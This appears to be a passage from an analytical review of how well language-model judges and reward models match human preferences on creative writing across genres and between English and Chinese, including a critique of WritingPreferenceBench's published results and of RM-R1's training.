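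Specialist knowledge seems to be a common weak point. Chen and colleagues found that judges averaged 49.8% on the insight of medical reviews, across all models and prompts. In another example, a user asked about Streamable HTTP, a way of sending data that Anthropic had recently released, but the resulting technical survey mostly described a different streaming feature. Qwen3-Max treated the two as the same and gave the survey 8.85 out of 10, against a human score of 5.37. A reference answer can help judges a great deal, though most writing doesn't have one. On a task of deciding whether long chains of reasoning had reached the right answer, the judges' average rose from 54.9% to 81.7% when they had a reference answer.

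### Promotional writing

The promotional genre includes advertisements, slogans, speeches, blog posts and product reviews. One request is for an email to sell a backpack, with a catchy subject line, a vivid story about a user and a call to action at the end. A judge can easily see whether those parts are present, but whether the subject line is catchy is harder to judge. *Beyond Correctness* prints sample criteria for only five genres in its appendix, and none are for promotional writing, so it is hard to say what the annotators rewarded here. Judges averaged 59.6% in English, but all 14 were below 50% in Chinese.

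In a much larger test, *Creativity Benchmark*, Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025) collected 11,012 comparisons from 678 advertising and marketing professionals. Sixteen models wrote three kinds of text for 100 brands: an insight of under 10 words, a campaign idea of under 50 words, and a "wild" campaign idea of the same length. The professionals chose between two anonymous texts for the same brand, and the researchers used their votes to rank the models. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash then judged the same pairs in both orders, each with three prompts.

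The correlations between the 27 model-made rankings and the professionals' rankings ranged from 0.04 to 0.63, and 16 of them were 0.35 or lower. With 16 models to rank, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and only five of the 27 did.

The judges did best on wild ideas, where Claude 4 Sonnet's correlation was about 0.6 under all three prompts. They did worst on insights, where the prompt mattered a lot. GPT-4o's correlation there was 0.17 under a prompt based on an agency's creative brief and 0.52 under one adapted from a general writing benchmark. Nobody could have known beforehand which prompt would work better, so a company that picked one without a human check would have risked getting unreliable judgments.

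The correlations are low partly because the professionals had no strong favourites. Their top model would beat their bottom one in only about 61% of comparisons. Each model appeared in roughly 460 votes for each kind of text, so its win rate has a standard error of over 2 percentage points, and the win rates mostly lay between 45% and 55%. Some of the human ranking is therefore due to chance, and even a perfect judge would not reproduce it exactly. The professionals' choices also varied by country. Americans favoured OpenAI's o3, which ranked lower with Australian and British voters. Several of the model judges put o3 near the top, which is closer to the American ranking.

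*LLMAdBench* tests a narrower decision, on which human preferences are more consistent. Each pair of chatbot replies contains the same advertisement in different places, so the replies differ in the advertisement's placement, not its wording. When the researchers split the human data into random halves, the preferred positions were nearly the same in both, with a reliability of about 0.97. People as a group clearly had preferences that a judge could have learned, such as wanting the advertisement nearer the end when it was labelled "sponsored". Yet the eight leading models tested had systematically different preferences, and even the most stable of them reversed about a quarter of its decisions when the order of the replies was switched.

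### Non-fiction and fiction

For essays, biographies, travel writing and reviews, annotators assessed factual accuracy, depth, and whether the writer's emotion and experience seemed genuine. Language models wrote these texts without having had the experiences they described, so annotators could only reward a convincing impression of experience, and a judge has to guess which impression convinced them. The judges averaged 56.1% in English and 61.2% in Chinese. Neither figure passes the strict test, because there are relatively few pairs.

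Fiction has the most pairs of any genre, which makes the differences between judges easier to see. The judges averaged 53.2% in English, but this slight edge over guessing was not shared by all of them. Five scored above the range expected from guessing (44.5% to 55.5%), five scored within it and four scored below it. Doubao-1.5-Pro picked the story the annotators preferred 71.0% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only 40.8%. A developer who trained a model on DeepSeek-R1's verdicts on these stories would, on balance, have pushed it away from what the annotators liked.

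The annotators wanted consistent characters, original plots and stories told through action, dialogue and detail. A story that spells out its characters' feelings is easier to follow and gives a judge something definite to praise. That may be why some judges preferred the rejected stories, but no one has tested this explanation on these pairs.

Model judges do much better at deciding whether a story is complete or has a particular tone than at deciding which of two similar stories is better. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), people labelled 100 samples for attributes such as adherence to the prompt, completeness, genre and tone. A model judge agreed with the combined human labels 89.9% of the time, and the people agreed with one another 91.6% of the time.

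Judges also look more reliable when their ratings are averaged over many stories, because random errors on individual stories cancel out. According to the survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), model ratings correlate highly with human ratings when they rank story-writing systems, but only moderately or weakly on single stories. A judge can therefore be good enough to tell which of two models writes better fiction but still be a poor choice for picking the better of two stories, which is its task in training.

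The survey also reports that asking a model to map out a story's events and their causes before scoring it raised the correlation with human ratings by 3.6% to 16.6% in relative terms. This fits the LitBench finding that judges were right more often when their explanations discussed the plot.

Scoring stories one at a time can also fail to separate them. The Llama judge that Tutone and colleagues tested gave every AI-written story full marks for originality, value, effectiveness and several other qualities, so its scores could not have ranked those stories on any of these qualities. This matters for WritingPreferenceBench because all of its texts are AI-written. Forcing a choice between two texts produces an answer, but it doesn't guarantee that the judge has detected a difference.

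### Poetry

The judges average 64.7% on poetry, their highest score for any English genre, and none scored below 50%. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since it rests on only 25 pairs, and the paper doesn't print the poetry criteria. *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. It uses 90 English poems that an earlier team had collected: 30 from *Poetry*, a leading magazine, 30 from magazines that pay $5 to $10 a poem, and 30 from a beginners' forum where nobody had praised them. A good judge should rank the poems in that order.

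Claude 3 Opus compared the poems on quality in groups of 15. Averaged over many groups, its ranking had a correlation of up to 0.87 with the order of the three sources, while GPT-4o reached 0.82. Claude's figure fell to 0.57 when all 90 poems were in one prompt. Comparison seems to have been important, because when the models had to place each poem in one of the three classes without seeing the others, they overused the middle class, and a 2023 version of GPT-4 called no poem bad.

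These results are impressive for models from 2024, but the collection dates from 2015, so the models may have seen some of the poems in training, perhaps with the magazine's name attached. The poems also differed in quality much more than two competent AI poems would.

The earlier team's non-expert judges, however, tended to prefer the beginners' poems. Their quality ratings of the same poems had a correlation of −0.33 with the order of the sources. Sawicki and colleagues conclude that the models outperformed non-experts, which is true if the magazine editors are right. But if the purpose is to predict what most people enjoy, the same evidence counts against the models.

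In *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026), a judge's scores had a correlation of 0.74 with one person's ratings of 30 poems and 0.89 with the same person's ratings of 30 texts about recorded meetings, a more factual task. The researchers suggest that factual coverage gives the judge a more concrete standard, which is plausible, but with 30 texts of each kind the difference could be due to chance. In *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry* (2025), model judges overlooked breaches of metre that scholars penalised heavily, even though the rules of formal verse should also provide a concrete standard.

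### Scripts and role-playing

For scripts, the annotators looked for believable dialogue, characters with clear motives, and practical directions on tone, movement, sound, sets and props. A judge that reads a script as if it were a short story might miss some of this, because stage directions interrupt the prose and good dialogue often leaves out what a narrator would explain. This might account for the 32.4% average in English, but that is a guess, and the average covers only 23 pairs. The average for the 11 Chinese pairs was 62.3%, so the results don't suggest that models are generally unable to judge scripts.

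*DramaBench* (Ma, Huang and Lin, 2025) tested which aspects of a script a model can assess. Eight models continued professionally written short dramas, and Qwen3-Max labelled the results, for example by marking each line of dialogue as in or out of character. People then checked 188 scripts. Their agreement with the model was moderate (a kappa between 0.42 and 0.53) on logic, emotion and the handling of conflict. There was no significant agreement on character consistency or on how efficiently the plot moved.

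Those last two results may reflect the scripts more than the judge. Qwen3-Max marked only about 1% of lines as out of character and counted 93% of events as moving the plot forward. When nearly everything gets the same label, there is little variation for a measure of agreement to detect. Qwen3-Max was also one of the eight writers, and its own scripts came first for emotional depth.

*CML-Bench* (2025) reports a much higher figure, a rank correlation of 0.80 between its automated scores and ten people's ratings of dialogue, character and plot in excerpts from five films. Five films are too few to support much of a conclusion, and finished films differ from one another more obviously than two AI scripts written for the same request.

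Human readers often disagree about scripts too. In *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026), five readers, including a screenwriter and a producer of short dramas, compared 45 pairs of scripts and could call a tie. Two readers gave the same verdict 52% of the time (a kappa of about 0.20). If ties were not allowed, the same kappa would mean about 60% agreement, so a judge that scored 60% on such scripts would do about as well as a person. When the readers preferred a human script to an AI one, they most often criticised the AI's dialogue. They found the AI scripts better structured. If model judges also find structure easier to assess than dialogue, they will tend to reward what AI scripts already do well.

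The role-playing scores (49.8% in English and 46.7% in Chinese) come from too few pairs (29 and 13) to support any conclusion. Of the 28 individual scores, only Gemini 2.5 Pro's 72.4% in English falls outside the range expected from guessing, and about one of the 28 would do so by chance.

### Humour

The "funny" genre in WritingPreferenceBench includes fan fiction, gaming humour, hip-hop culture and internet slang, but few ordinary jokes. Many of the texts are meant to be absurd. One task is to write a fragmented stream of consciousness set in the Japanese animated series *Neon Genesis Evangelion*, at the moment when all human minds dissolve into one another. The annotators rewarded deliberate breaks with logic, wordplay from the right subculture and layered irony. A judge that favours clear, well-organised prose would mark down these features. No judge reached 60% in either language, and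 the averages were 48.9% and 45.3%.

Model judges also do poorly on more familiar comedy. *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) used records from an online version of *Cards Against Humanity*, a party game in which players complete a sentence with the funniest card. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, chose from the same ten cards as a human player and matched the player's choice 13% to 18% of the time. All five did better than guessing (10%) but worse than always choosing the most popular card (19%).

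The scores of 13% to 18% look worse than they are because there were ten options. The rough Bradley–Terry conversion used for StoryRMB's four-way choices puts them at 57% to 66% on pairs, which is no worse than many scores on WritingPreferenceBench. One player's choice is also hard for anybody to predict, and we can't tell from the game records how often a second player would have agreed.

The models had something like a shared taste. Pairs of models picked the same card in 21% to 45% of rounds, more often than any model matched the human. Four of the five chose cards about bodily functions in 31% to 40% of rounds, against 21% for people, and all five chose fewer cards about politics than people did. Some of this agreement was unrelated to humour, since every model favoured certain positions in the list. The researchers looked for groups of players whose humour the models matched well but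 found no evidence of any.

*Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (Sakabe, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer idea of what goes wrong. In the Japanese game *Oogiri*, players give funny answers to a prompt. For each of 200 prompts, people and three models rated several answers from 0 to 4. Some of the answers were winning jokes from other prompts, which made no sense with the new prompt. The table shows the average funniness ratings.

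| Answer | People | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, most votes | 2.56 | 2.64 | 3.36 | 2.78 |
| Human, average votes | 1.91 | 2.60 | 3.30 | 2.61 |
| Human, fewest votes | 1.23 | 2.46 | 3.24 | 2.53 |
| Winning joke from another prompt | 0.68 | 2.41 | 3.29 | 2.18 |
| Deliberately serious answer | 0.98 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

The models could tell serious answers from jokes, but they rated the jokes much alike. Gemini rated jokes written for a different prompt almost as highly as the best ones written for the right prompt. Across all the answers, the models' funniness ratings correlated with people's at only 0.17 to 0.27. People tended to find an answer funny when they could relate to it, while the models' ratings followed novelty most closely, which may explain why Gemini rated the misplaced jokes so highly.

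Model judges compare better with people in two smaller studies, mainly because the people agreed so little with each other. *HumorGen* (2026) reports that a judge matched the human consensus on 58.3% of 60 pairs of jokes. This is well above chance, as the paper claims, only if ties count as a third possible answer, because the Wilson interval of 46% to 70% includes 50%. Agreement among the three human evaluators was 31.7%. *HumorRank* (2026) used 90 pairs in which both jokes were reasonably funny, and found no significant difference between how well a Llama judge agreed with two of the study's annotators and how well people agreed with each other. The judge may have been as good as a person, or the sample may have been too small to show a difference.

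## Judging English and judging Chinese

The 14 judges on WritingPreferenceBench agreed with the annotators on an average of 55.5% of the English pairs and 52.0% of the Chinese ones, and 12 of them did better in English. The judges did much worse in Chinese on some genres and much better on others. The two halves of the dataset also differ in more than language, so the average gap is not clear evidence of a mild handicap in Chinese.

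### How much the gap varies between judges

In *Beyond Correctness*, o4-mini's accuracy drops the most from English to Chinese, by 13.1 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate judge in Chinese, drops by only 3.0. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B score higher in Chinese than in English, by 2.7 and 4.1 points.

Each gap combines the sampling errors of two scores, so its standard error is

√(2,500/1,200 + 2,500/600) = 2.5 points.

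Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation only for gaps of about 5 points or more. Five judges have gaps that large: o4-mini, Doubao-1.5-Pro, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and, barely, Claude 4 Opus. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B don't, so their higher Chinese scores may be due to chance.

The count of 12 judges out of 14 is weaker evidence than it seems because all 14 read the same pairs. Under a strict test that treats them as a single judge, the average gap is 1.4 standard errors from zero. If their errors overlap as much as those of the panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the gap is about 2.1 standard errors from zero. The average gap is probably real, but it could be very small.

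Doubao-1.5-Pro and o3 dropped by nearly the same amount, 6.2 and 6.1 points, although Ying and colleagues cite Doubao-1.5-Pro as relatively consistent across languages and o3 as an example of severe degradation. Only o4-mini clearly stands out. The gaps of the other 13 judges have a standard deviation of 3.1 points, not much more than the 2.5 that sampling error alone would produce.

### Opposite gaps in different genres

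The next table gives the average change from English to Chinese in the five largest genres. As before, the standard errors are calculated as if the 14 judges were one.

| Genre | Chinese minus English, points | Standard error | Judges that did better in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotional writing | −22.1 | 5.7 | 0 of 14 |
| Functional documents | −15.3 | 5.8 | 0 of 14 |
| Funny writing | −3.6 | 5.9 | 3 of 14 |
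| Non-fiction | +5.1 | 7.9 | 10 of 14 |
| Fiction | +12.5 | 4.7 | 13 of 14 |

The gaps for promotional writing, functional documents and fiction are all more than two standard errors from zero, even on this strict test. Without fiction, the judges would have averaged 56.3% in English and 46.4% in Chinese, a gap of about ten points. On fiction alone, they did better in Chinese by an even larger margin. These differences partly cancel out, leaving an overall gap of 3.5 points, so a benchmark with more fiction could have shown no gap.

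The mix of genres is nearly the same in both languages, so it isn't the cause of the overall gap. If the Chinese half had exactly the English mix, the Chinese average would be 51.8% instead of 52.0%.

Genre also helps explain o4-mini's unusually large drop. It lost about as much as the other judges on promotional and functional writing, but it was the only one that didn't improve on fiction. The Chinese stories seem to have been particularly hard for the OpenAI models to judge: both scored 50.6% on them, while each of the other 12 judges scored at least 59.9%.

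The results are the reverse of what we would expect if the judges simply read Chinese less well. Accuracy would then fall in every genre, and arguably most in fiction, which depends heavily on idiom and tone, while a missing section in a business proposal is easy to spot in any language.

### Two halves made by different people

Ying and colleagues kept the English requests culturally neutral and, rather than translating them, adapted the Chinese ones to the conventions of Mandarin writing while keeping a parallel structure. The paper prints its sample requests in English without saying which half they belong to, but two look like Chinese school assignments. One is for a graduation speech signed by "Graduate Representative, Wang Chen". The other is for an essay of at least 800 words on "looking back" and "moving forward", which must discuss a historical figure and balance the two attitudes.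 A judge used to English essays might find such a piece formulaic, while a Chinese reader might think it does exactly what the form requires.

Different people also annotated each language, four for English and seven for Chinese. If three people scored each text, the average English annotator scored three-quarters of the English texts, so one person's dislikes could affect many of the English scores. A separate team of bilingual experts checked a sample of pairs to confirm that both groups applied the same standards. The paper doesn't report the sample size or the agreement rate.

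The annotators' scores suggest that the Chinese pairs should have been slightly easier to judge, since the chosen and rejected texts differ by 1.45 points on average in Chinese and 1.31 in English. But these gaps are comparable only if both groups of annotators used the scale in the same way, and they may not have. The Chinese annotators gave lower scores to both chosen and rejected texts, perhaps because they were stricter or because the models wrote worse Chinese.

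The reasons for the low scores may matter more than the size of the difference. The typical rejected English text got a 2, for competent but predictable work, while the typical rejected Chinese text got a 1, which the scoring guide reserves for faults such as a rigid template with a subheading at the start of every paragraph. In an advertisement or a proposal, a judge could easily mistake those subheadings for good organisation. If the Chinese annotators often rejected texts for this reason, that would explain why the judges scored below 50% on promotional and functional writing but did well on fiction, where subheadings are rare. This is a guess, but anyone with the full dataset could test it by counting the subheadings in the chosen and rejected texts.

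Length could also contribute to the overall gap. The chosen texts are longer than the rejected ones by a much wider margin in English than in Chinese, so a judge that favours long texts probably gains more in English. The share of pairs won by the longer text is unpublished, but suppose it were 65% in English and 57% in Chinese, which aren't extreme figures. A judge with a length bias of 20 points would then gain 3.0 points in English and 1.4 in Chinese, and that difference of 1.6 points is almost half of the average gap.

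### An experiment that would isolate language

To measure the effect of language itself, researchers would have to show the judges the same pairs in both languages. Professional translators could translate each pair into the other language. Bilingual readers would then choose the better text in each version, with different readers for the two versions so that nobody remembers an earlier choice.

The new labels are necessary because a story preferred for its wordplay may no longer be preferred once it is translated. Translating in both directions also matters because, if the researchers translated only from English, every Chinese text would be a translation, and a lower score in Chinese might just mean that translated prose is hard to judge.

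Using the same pairs in both languages would also make the estimate of the accuracy gap more precise. If a judge is right in one language and wrong in the other on a share d of n pairs, the standard error of the gap is roughly √(d/n). If d were 30% across all 1,800 pairs, the standard error would be 1.3 percentage points, about half the present figure.

A cheaper first step, requiring no new readers, would be to machine-translate the pairs and count how often each judge changes its verdict. If a judge nearly always picked the same text in both languages, language could hardly explain its lower Chinese score. Frequent changes would be harder to interpret, since some judges also change their verdicts when only the order of the texts is reversed.

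### Language bias on questions with right answers

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, used a similar design with exam questions. They kept 11,478 questions from a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, which professionals had translated from English into 14 other languages. For each question, they paired the correct answer with a wrong one and asked seven models which was better. When both answers were in the same language, they tested both orders and averaged the results. The content and the answer key are the same in every language, so a lower score can't be due to different annotators or different requests.

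The judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones, and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where two of the models did little better than guessing. A shortage of training text doesn't fully explain this order, because the judges did better in Italian than in Chinese or Japanese, which Zhou and colleagues class as having more resources. They suggest that similarity to English may also matter. The gap between English and the other languages was wider in the humanities and social sciences than in mathematics and engineering.

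This is good evidence that language can affect a judge's accuracy, but weaker evidence about judging writing, because the test also measures knowledge. A model that can't answer an economics question in Chinese will struggle to recognise the right answer, but it might still tell a lively story from a dull one. The study also suggests that accuracy should be lower in Chinese for most kinds of writing, which doesn't fit the results for fiction.

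Zhou and colleagues also paired English answers with answers in other languages and told the judges to ignore the language. Most models leaned towards the English answer when the question was in English. When it was in the other language, preferences varied by model. Aya Expanse still favoured English almost everywhere, while M-Prometheus, which was trained for multilingual judging, mostly favoured the other language.

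The preference for a language came only partly from a preference for predictable text. For M-Prometheus, the correlation between an answer's perplexity and the judge's preference for it was only about −0.3 to −0.4. Language explained a good deal of the remaining variation for Yoruba but little for Chinese.

Mixed pairs could also affect results on WritingPreferenceBench, because a judge that favors English might choose an English reply to a Chinese request. But the automated filter probably removed most replies in the wrong language.

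### When the annotators matter more than the language

Researchers have had data on human preferences in many languages for some time. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) released 16,038 votes from the public site Chatbot Arena, including 8,842 on English conversations and 1,823 on Chinese ones. But visitors wrote their own prompts and voted on the replies, so the prompts and the voters differ between languages there too.

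Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, controlled the requests more tightly by translating 20 English requests into French, Spanish, Norwegian, Hindi, Urdu and Yoruba. Five models answered them in each language. With a larger English set, this produced 2,205 comparisons of chat answers. A fluent annotator compared each pair on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and could declare a tie on any of them. Twelve models then judged the same pairs, with instructions in the language of the answers.

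The main measure is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to each possible verdict (A, B or a tie). For each verdict, let P be the share of the judge's uses of it that were correct, and R the share of the cases that called for it in which the judge gave it. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

and macro-F1 is the average over the three verdicts. A judge that never declares a tie gets zero for that verdict. The table shows the results averaged over the five criteria.

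| Language | 12 judges, macro-F1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, macro-F1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, accuracy, % | Ties among human labels, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 52.0 | 65.5 | 83.1 | 29.1 |
| Urdu | 44.3 | 54.2 | 67.7 | 51.7 |
| Spanish | 37.4 | 48.1 | 69.1 | 49.1 |
| French | 35.6 | 41.6 | 63.7 | 58.6 |
| Norwegian | 35.1 | 44.4 | 65.6 | 51.5 |
| English | 32.2 | 42.5 | 59.3 | 58.9 |
| Yoruba | 31.4 | 49.7 | 73.2 | 35.1 |

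English comes second to last, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is less accurate in English than in any other language, including Yoruba. Gemini is unlikely to understand Yoruba better than English, so poor comprehension probably doesn't explain the result. The larger set of English requests doesn't explain it either, because the English average barely changes (31.8) when only the shared requests are counted.

The share of ties, shown in the last column, is a better explanation. Judges declare ties much less often than the annotators did, so they lose accuracy where the annotators declared many. Gemini's accuracy falls almost steadily as the share of ties rises, from Hindi, with the fewest ties, to English, with the most. The Hindi annotators also preferred the longer answer on overall quality about 87% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 61% in English. Judges tend to prefer longer answers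 too, so the Hindi labels were easier to match.

Yoruba's average is low for a different reason. Several small models often failed to give a readable verdict in Yoruba, and Phi-4-mini gave one only 1.9% of the time. Part of the apparent language effect therefore comes from models not answering in the required format.

Mikhailov and colleagues warn that the differences can't be attributed to language alone. Only 15 annotators covered all seven languages, and one person labelled each comparison before a reviewer checked it, so individual habits could have a large effect. They could also have a large effect in WritingPreferenceBench. It doesn't allow ties, but its English and Chinese annotators could easily differ as much in what they disliked as people differ in how readily they declare a tie.

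### What judges miss in Chinese writing

*Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry* (October 2025) gives the clearest example of judges missing something that Chinese readers notice. Six small open models wrote about 15,000 poems in the style of the Tang dynasty, whose poets followed strict rules on line length, tone and rhyme. Each model then scored the poems from 1 to 5 on metre, theme, emotion, imagery and language. Two scholars, one of whom co-wrote the study, scored 150 poems by Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek, the three models that the others had rated highest.

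The model judges rated Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek about equally. The scholars clearly preferred Qwen, with an average of 4.53 against 3.76 for Gemma and 3.72 for DeepSeek. Gemma scored 4.56 for theme but only 1.72 for metre. It often wrote four lines of seven characters when asked for a different form, such as eight lines of five. One of its lines, about old dreams drifting away like smoke, ends with the English word "blown".

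These faults are plain enough that a short program could find them by counting the characters in each line and searching for the English word. Yet for Gemma's poems, the correlation between the judges' average scores and the scholars' scores was −0.18 for metre, which is not distinguishable from zero, and 0.62 for theme. Across all 150 poems, the correlation ranged from 0.10 for imagery to 0.31 for theme. Averaging six judges didn't help, because they all missed the same faults.

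The study includes no English poems, so it can't show whether the judges are worse in Chinese than in English. The judges were also small models, with about 7 to 16 billion parameters, and only one scholar scored each poem. A leading model would probably detect an English word in a Chinese poem, though it might still miss an error in the tones.

*HoWToBench* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on modern Chinese writing, from fiction and poetry to contracts and speeches. Nine language models wrote texts for 221 requests, and two human annotators rated each text. GPT-4o scored the same texts using a detailed rubric, and its ranking of the nine models correlated at 0.89 with the human ranking. Scoring each aspect of a text separately and combining the scores with explicit weights raised the correlation to 0.93.

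A small English trial with 17 requests gave correlations of 0.81 for the rubric and 0.85 for the weighted method. These results show no sign that judges are worse at ranking models in Chinese, but correlations based on nine models are too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference.

The results for individual texts were much weaker. Feng and colleagues describe GPT-4o's and GLM-4's agreement with people as very poor, while two human experts' ratings correlated at 0.67. The five judges they compared agreed with one another more than GPT-4o and GLM-4 agreed with people. WritingPreferenceBench is closer to the harder task of judging individual texts because it requires a verdict on every pair.

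Feng and colleagues also tested whether a judge could detect that a text was in the wrong genre. They converted each of 50 Chinese texts into a comment, a letter, an official document and a poem, but left the original request unchanged. The judge, which chose its own criteria, should have lowered its scores, but its average rose slightly for three of the genres and from 6.82 to 7.64 for poems. A judge this insensitive to genre would probably miss what Chinese annotators wanted from an advertisement or a business document. The test was not run in English, so the same weakness may exist in English too.

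### Training data or different standards?

All 14 judges did worse in Chinese than in English on promotional and functional writing, and 13 did better in Chinese on fiction. These patterns are very consistent, although Ying and colleagues report "no consistent patterns" in the differences between the two languages. They attribute the gaps to imbalances in each model's training data and think differences in language structure or aesthetic principles are a less likely cause.

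Comparing judges from Chinese and American companies partly tests the training-data explanation, since the Chinese companies' models have probably seen a larger share of Chinese text. Both groups judged the same pairs, so any difference in difficulty between the English and Chinese halves should affect them about equally. On average, the eight Chinese companies' models dropped by 1.8 points from English to Chinese, and the six American companies' models dropped by 5.9. The gap between these drops has a standard error of about 2 points, so it offers some support for the explanation.

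However, the results by genre show that this difference doesn't come from the two genres where judges lost the most:

| Genre | Chinese companies' judges, Chinese minus English | American companies' judges, Chinese minus English |
|---|---|---|
| Promotional writing | −21.7 | −22.6 |
| Functional documents | −15.6 | −14.8 |
| Funny writing | −2.1 | −5.5 |
| Non-fiction | +10.1 | −1.6 |
| Fiction | +16.1 | +7.8 |

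On promotional and functional writing, the two groups lost almost the same amount. If a lack of Chinese training data had caused these losses, ByteDance's models should have had an advantage over Anthropic's. Training data is a more plausible explanation for the differences in fiction and non-fiction, though the fiction result depends heavily on OpenAI's judges. The four judges from Google and Anthropic gained 11.9 points in fiction, much closer to the Chinese companies' average.

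The companies' training data may still share an imbalance, such as many Chinese web novels, which are plentiful, but relatively little good Chinese advertising. However, ignorance of Chinese advertising would only lead to guessing, and the judges' average of 37.5% is well below chance. The judges may have applied English conventions to Chinese advertisements, or the Chinese annotators may have been unusually hard on a style that language models prefer.

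The published scores can't separate those two possibilities, but ratings from a new group of Chinese readers could. If the new readers agreed with the original annotators on the promotional pairs, the judges would be poor at judging Chinese advertising. If they often agreed with the judges instead, much of the gap would come from the tastes of the seven people who labelled the Chinese half.

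## Do reward models trained on preferences judge writing better?

Ying and colleagues also tested seven reward models on WritingPreferenceBench. They report a mean accuracy of 58.2%, against 53.9% for the 14 prompted judges, and conclude that prompting a general-purpose model "cannot match task-specific training". But the reward models' scores vary widely, and one model accounts for nearly all of their lead.

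### Seven reward models on WritingPreferenceBench

The number in each name gives the model's approximate size, so 7B means about seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

| Reward model | Type | English, % | Chinese, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8 | 73.3 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Sequence classifier | 62.6 | 55.6 |
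| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Sequence classifier | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| AceMath-7B | Sequence classifier | 46.8 | 53.5 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Sequence classifier | 46.8 | 51.2 |

The abstract of *Beyond Correctness* compares the sequence classifiers' mean of 52.7% with 81.8% for "generative reward models". The 52.7% is an average over four models and two languages, but the 81.8% is one model's English score. The three generative models average about 64.5% over both languages, so the gap is about 12 points rather than 29.

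The six reward models other than RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B average 54.5%, within a point of the prompted judges. In English they do slightly worse than the prompted judges, at 54.8% against 55.5%. None of them beats Gemini 2.5 Pro in either language.

The classifiers' mean is also a poor guide to how each one performed. RM-Mistral-7B scored 62.6% in English, almost nine standard errors above guessing, and only two of the 14 prompted judges did better. It is a small model with no special training in literary taste, so general preference training can produce a decent judge of writing, although the other three classifiers' results show that it often doesn't.

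### Problems in the published table

AceMath-7B is a reward model for mathematics, and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B is a general-purpose one nearly four times its size. The table gives them the same overall English score, the same genre spread, and the same scores in seven of the eight genres. They differ only on functional documents, by one point. Such a close match is very unlikely for two models this different, so one row is probably a copy of the other. The AceMath row is more likely to be the copy, because the overall score of 46.8% fits Skywork's functional score slightly better.

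Leaving out AceMath's English score would raise the classifiers' average only to 53.5%. But the duplicate also affects the text's claim that three of the four classifiers score below 50% in their weaker language. In the table, only two do, and they are the two whose rows match.

The row for RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B gives 85.9% for English scripts, which doesn't match any whole number of correct pairs out of the genre's 23. Nineteen correct would give 82.6% and 20 would give 87.0%, and a few missing replies wouldn't explain the difference. The figure is probably a typo, and it barely affects the total. The text also gives the best generative score in Chinese as 64.5%, while the table gives 73.3%. The table's figure is at least consistent with the model's scores by genre, which add up to 440 correct pairs out of 600.

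Scores by genre aren't fully comparable between the reward models and the prompted judges, because some pairs seem to be assigned to different genres. Based on the pair counts implied by the Chinese scores, the reward-model table appears to count 13 promotional pairs as functional documents and 12 non-fiction pairs as fiction. In English, about 24 pairs seem to have moved from non-fiction to fiction. This doesn't affect the overall scores.

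On Chinese promotional writing, the seven reward models averaged 49.0%, while the prompted judges averaged 37.5% and all scored below 50%. The sorting can't explain a difference this large, because the reward models would still have averaged about 44% if they had got all 13 of the moved pairs wrong. They did about as well as guessing on these texts, but they didn't share the prompted judges' strong preference for the ones that annotators rejected.

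### How RM-R1 learns to judge

RM-R1 starts with an ordinary instruction-following model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. In the first stage, a stronger model, such as o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, receives a preference pair with the right answer and writes reasoning that justifies the answer. The smaller model then learns to reproduce about 8,700 of these explanations. Training one model to imitate another's output is called distillation.

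The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model reasons about a pair and gives a verdict, earning a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. A penalty limits how far the model drifts from where it started. According to *RM-R1*, distillation alone tends to make a model overfit to patterns in its examples, and the second stage is meant to correct this overfitting.

The finished model first classifies a request as "reasoning" or "chat". For a reasoning task, such as arithmetic, it solves the problem itself before comparing the answers. For chat, which presumably covers most creative writing, it writes weighted criteria, explains why it chose them, and compares the two texts while quoting from them.

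This procedure can't explain why RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B did so well, because the two RM-R1 models based on DeepSeek's work also write criteria. The training data has no obvious source of literary knowledge either, since it consists of general preference pairs, programming tasks and mathematics. The model came out months before the benchmark, so it can't have trained on the benchmark's labels.

The distillation stage is a more plausible explanation. The DeepSeek versions skipped it because their starting models had already learned to reason at length, so only the Qwen2.5 version was trained on explanations written specifically to justify preferences. But o3, one of the teacher models named in the paper, scored 48.1% when prompted to judge the same English pairs. A distilled model can outperform its teacher, especially when the teacher was given the right answers, but a lead of 34 points would be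 extraordinary.

Results on general benchmarks don't suggest that this model is exceptional either. It averaged 73.9% on three standard tests of reward models, between the 7B DeepSeek version (69.2%) and the 14B version (79.6%). Yet it beat the 14B version by 19 points on the English writing pairs.

### A rerun that gives a much lower score

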